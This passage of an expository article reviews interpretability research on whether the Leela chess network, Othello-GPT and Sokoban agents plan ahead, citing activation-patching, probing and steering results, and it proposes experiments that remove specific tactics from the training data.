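*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Cruz used Jenner and colleagues' 22,000 puzzles for lines of up to five moves, and another 2,200 for lines of seven. Patching the square where the fifth move lands affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe could read the seventh move only slightly better from the trained network than from an untrained one. The network's look-ahead therefore seems to reach about seven moves, so a checkmate in five, which takes nine moves, would be beyond it.

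The strength of the effect depends on which squares the moves share. Cruz labels each puzzle by numbering, in order, the squares where the three moves land. In a "112" puzzle, the reply captures the piece that just moved and the third move lands elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle, the moves land on three different squares, and in a "122" puzzle, the player recaptures on the square of the reply. The third move's square matters most in 112 puzzles, less in 123, and least in 122. L12H12 has a strong effect only in 112 puzzles.

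The same order appears later in the line. If the third and fourth moves share a square and the fifth goes elsewhere, the fifth move's square matters a great deal, and L12H12 can carry information from it directly to the first move's square. The same head thus carries information back from moves at different distances into the future. It is not obvious why a network that had learned every tactic separately would reuse one head in this way.

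Other results suggest that the network has specialised parts. The attention head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while the head L12H17 matters more when it does not. A general procedure for following moves should not need separate parts for these cases, although a program might reasonably include a shortcut for checkmates.

Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines. This required puzzles with two plausible first moves, each followed by a fairly predictable reply and third move, with neither line ending in checkmate. Of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. So the network compares the later consequences of at least two moves, which is closer to search than anything Jenner and colleagues had shown. A pattern-based network could also produce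 this result if it scored two familiar tactics and picked the higher score. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that the network drops

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move T82 would choose after each layer by switching off the calculations in all later layers and sending the result to the output. The choices improve unevenly. In games between these shortened versions, ratings were 993 after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

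Sandmann and colleagues used the criteria of Jenner and colleagues to select 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the full network drops a winning move that a middle layer preferred. They also used these puzzles to test search. The same criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Both counts cover only hard puzzles. Their figures for an unselected set of 10,000 imply that about 450 were forgotten puzzles and that the network never found the solution to about 690 more.

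They repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to find out whether the calculation had failed. It had not:

- Patching the third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers.
- Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights.
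- A probe could read the third move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones.

The moves that the network plays instead suggest why it drops the solution. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and its first move is usually a check or a capture. In 68.3%, the network chooses a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers have a learned preference for safety, and measured it with Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats:

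$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

Here π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability of move *m* after layer ℓ, *s* is the position, *s<sub>m</sub>* is the position after the move, and *c* is the concept's score. The result is the average change in that score if the program picked its move with these probabilities. The early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers give more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

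Sandmann and colleagues then changed the preference. Using positions from ordinary play, they found the direction in the activations that most affects the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. Shifting layer 13's activations in the opposite direction recovered the solution in 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the unselected set, the share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

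These experiments show that look-ahead supports the winning move, while the preference for safety works against it. Cutting the route from the future move makes the winning move less likely, and weakening the preference for safety makes it more likely. Most of the conflict seems to come late, because the network's first choice is still right in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before the last step of the final layer.

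The preference for safety behaves like a general heuristic. One fixed change to the activations, calculated from ordinary positions, alters the choice in thousands of puzzles. The preference is also usually right outside puzzles. The network probably rejects these winning moves because such positions were too rare in training for it to learn exceptions to the preference. Training did not specifically teach it to reject them, since the search that produces its training targets would have put an average of 93.1% of its visits on these moves.

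The case for look-ahead is weaker than the 71.7% suggests, for two reasons. In the unselected set, the change solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so some of the improvement may come from playing more aggressively, which puzzles reward. A weak middle layer can also choose a sacrifice because it gives check, without seeing what follows. Sandmann and colleagues tested the second possibility on forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the next-to-last layer had the right move. Setting the one weight in L12H12 to zero removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the rest, the network either had other routes for the same information or did not depend on it.

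### Othello-GPT

Researchers trained Othello-GPT to predict legal moves, not to win, so the task did not require planning. Its input is a list of the moves so far, so it has to compute which discs are on the board and whose they are. A short procedure can do this by replaying the game from the start and turning over the discs that each move encloses.

Researchers who examined the network in 2024 found many separate rules instead, each covering a small part of the board. A rule might cover what happens to a few discs when a player has just filled a particular square. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a compact algorithm alongside this "bag of heuristics". Sandmann and colleagues mention a similar finding that language models appear to do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general method.

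Othello-GPT shows that a network can do a task with many local rules even when a short algorithm exists, so good play alone is not evidence that a network uses an algorithm. But a game of Othello can last 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers, too few to replay a long game one move at a time. Following three moves in chess takes far fewer steps, so this limit may not apply to Leela.

### Planning in Sokoban

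Sokoban provides much clearer evidence of learned planning. The player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards, without search or a built-in model of the rules. Its network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps a memory between runs. It runs them three times before each step.

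For each square, probes could predict from the agent's memory whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level, the routes became more accurate during the 15 extra rounds of computation.

Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, and altered its memory so that it represented the longer route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the longer route. "Random" means a change of similar size in an arbitrary direction.

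| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random | Route of a box | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same type of network and tested it on harder levels. A probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the planned direction of a box changed what the agent did in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, because the agent often does not make a push that would obviously trap the box. The agent also sometimes walks in circles before a push it cannot undo, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles.

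The network could also plan on larger levels. It had trained on 10 × 10 grids, and its last layers accepted only that size. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes, it solved a 13 × 17 level. Part of this ability comes from the network's convolutional design, but memorised levels would not have helped it solve the larger one.

Researchers disagree about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues think its method resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once, and they show examples of it abandoning a blocked route for a longer one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent assigns values to competing plans and picks the best, although they had low confidence in this negative result. In 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues described part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.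 Certain filters extend a route one square at a time from both ends. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last steps, which lets another route develop.

Nobody yet has that sort of explanation for Leela. The Sokoban agent can plan with a few filters because it applies them repeatedly. T82 applies each of its 15 layers only once, and each layer has its own parameters, so it would have to learn a step of calculation separately in every layer where it needed one. Both research groups also report evidence of plans in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so repetition may not be essential. But Sokoban has no opponent, whereas a chess plan has to work against the opponent's best reply.

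### Tactics that never occurred in training

The most direct way to separate look-ahead from learned tactical patterns is to test tactics whose geometry never occurred in training. Researchers would need to control the training data, which is practical because Monroe and colleagues trained a strong Leela transformer on a fixed collection of games. The researchers could remove, for example, every position in which a bishop can retreat to block what would otherwise be checkmate by a rook along the edge of the board. Bishop retreats, rook checks and other ways of blocking a check would stay in the data, so the network could still learn each part of the tactic. Researchers would also have to remove positions a few moves earlier, because the search that produced the training targets would already have found the tactic there. They would then compare this network with one trained after removing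 the same number of random positions.

If the network calculates, it should find the missing defence almost as often as the comparison network. If it relies on learned tactics, it should play the sacrifice anyway and overrate its winning chances, much as KataGo overrates groups that form a loop.

p.b. proposed a variation that leaves the moves in the data. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate. For one type of tactic, they would remove the examples from the checkmate task only. The network would still know which moves to play, so with look-ahead it could follow them and discover the checkmate. p.b. expected it to fail almost completely. Jenner expected it to succeed if the missing tactic was narrow, and was less sure about a broad group, such as all checkmates on the back rank. Success would also be ambiguous if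 the two tasks shared most of the network, because knowledge from one could reach the other without any calculation.

A good test would vary the length of the tactic separately from its novelty. A network that looks ahead should become less accurate as the line gets longer, whether or not the geometry is familiar, while one that relies on learned patterns should become less accurate as the geometry gets less familiar, even when checkmate is only two moves away. Researchers could remove a rook's checkmate from the training data on one square, then on a whole file, then everywhere on the board, and measure how far the network's accuracy drops each time. These drops would show roughly where Leela belongs on Jenner's range between narrow patterns and a general algorithm.
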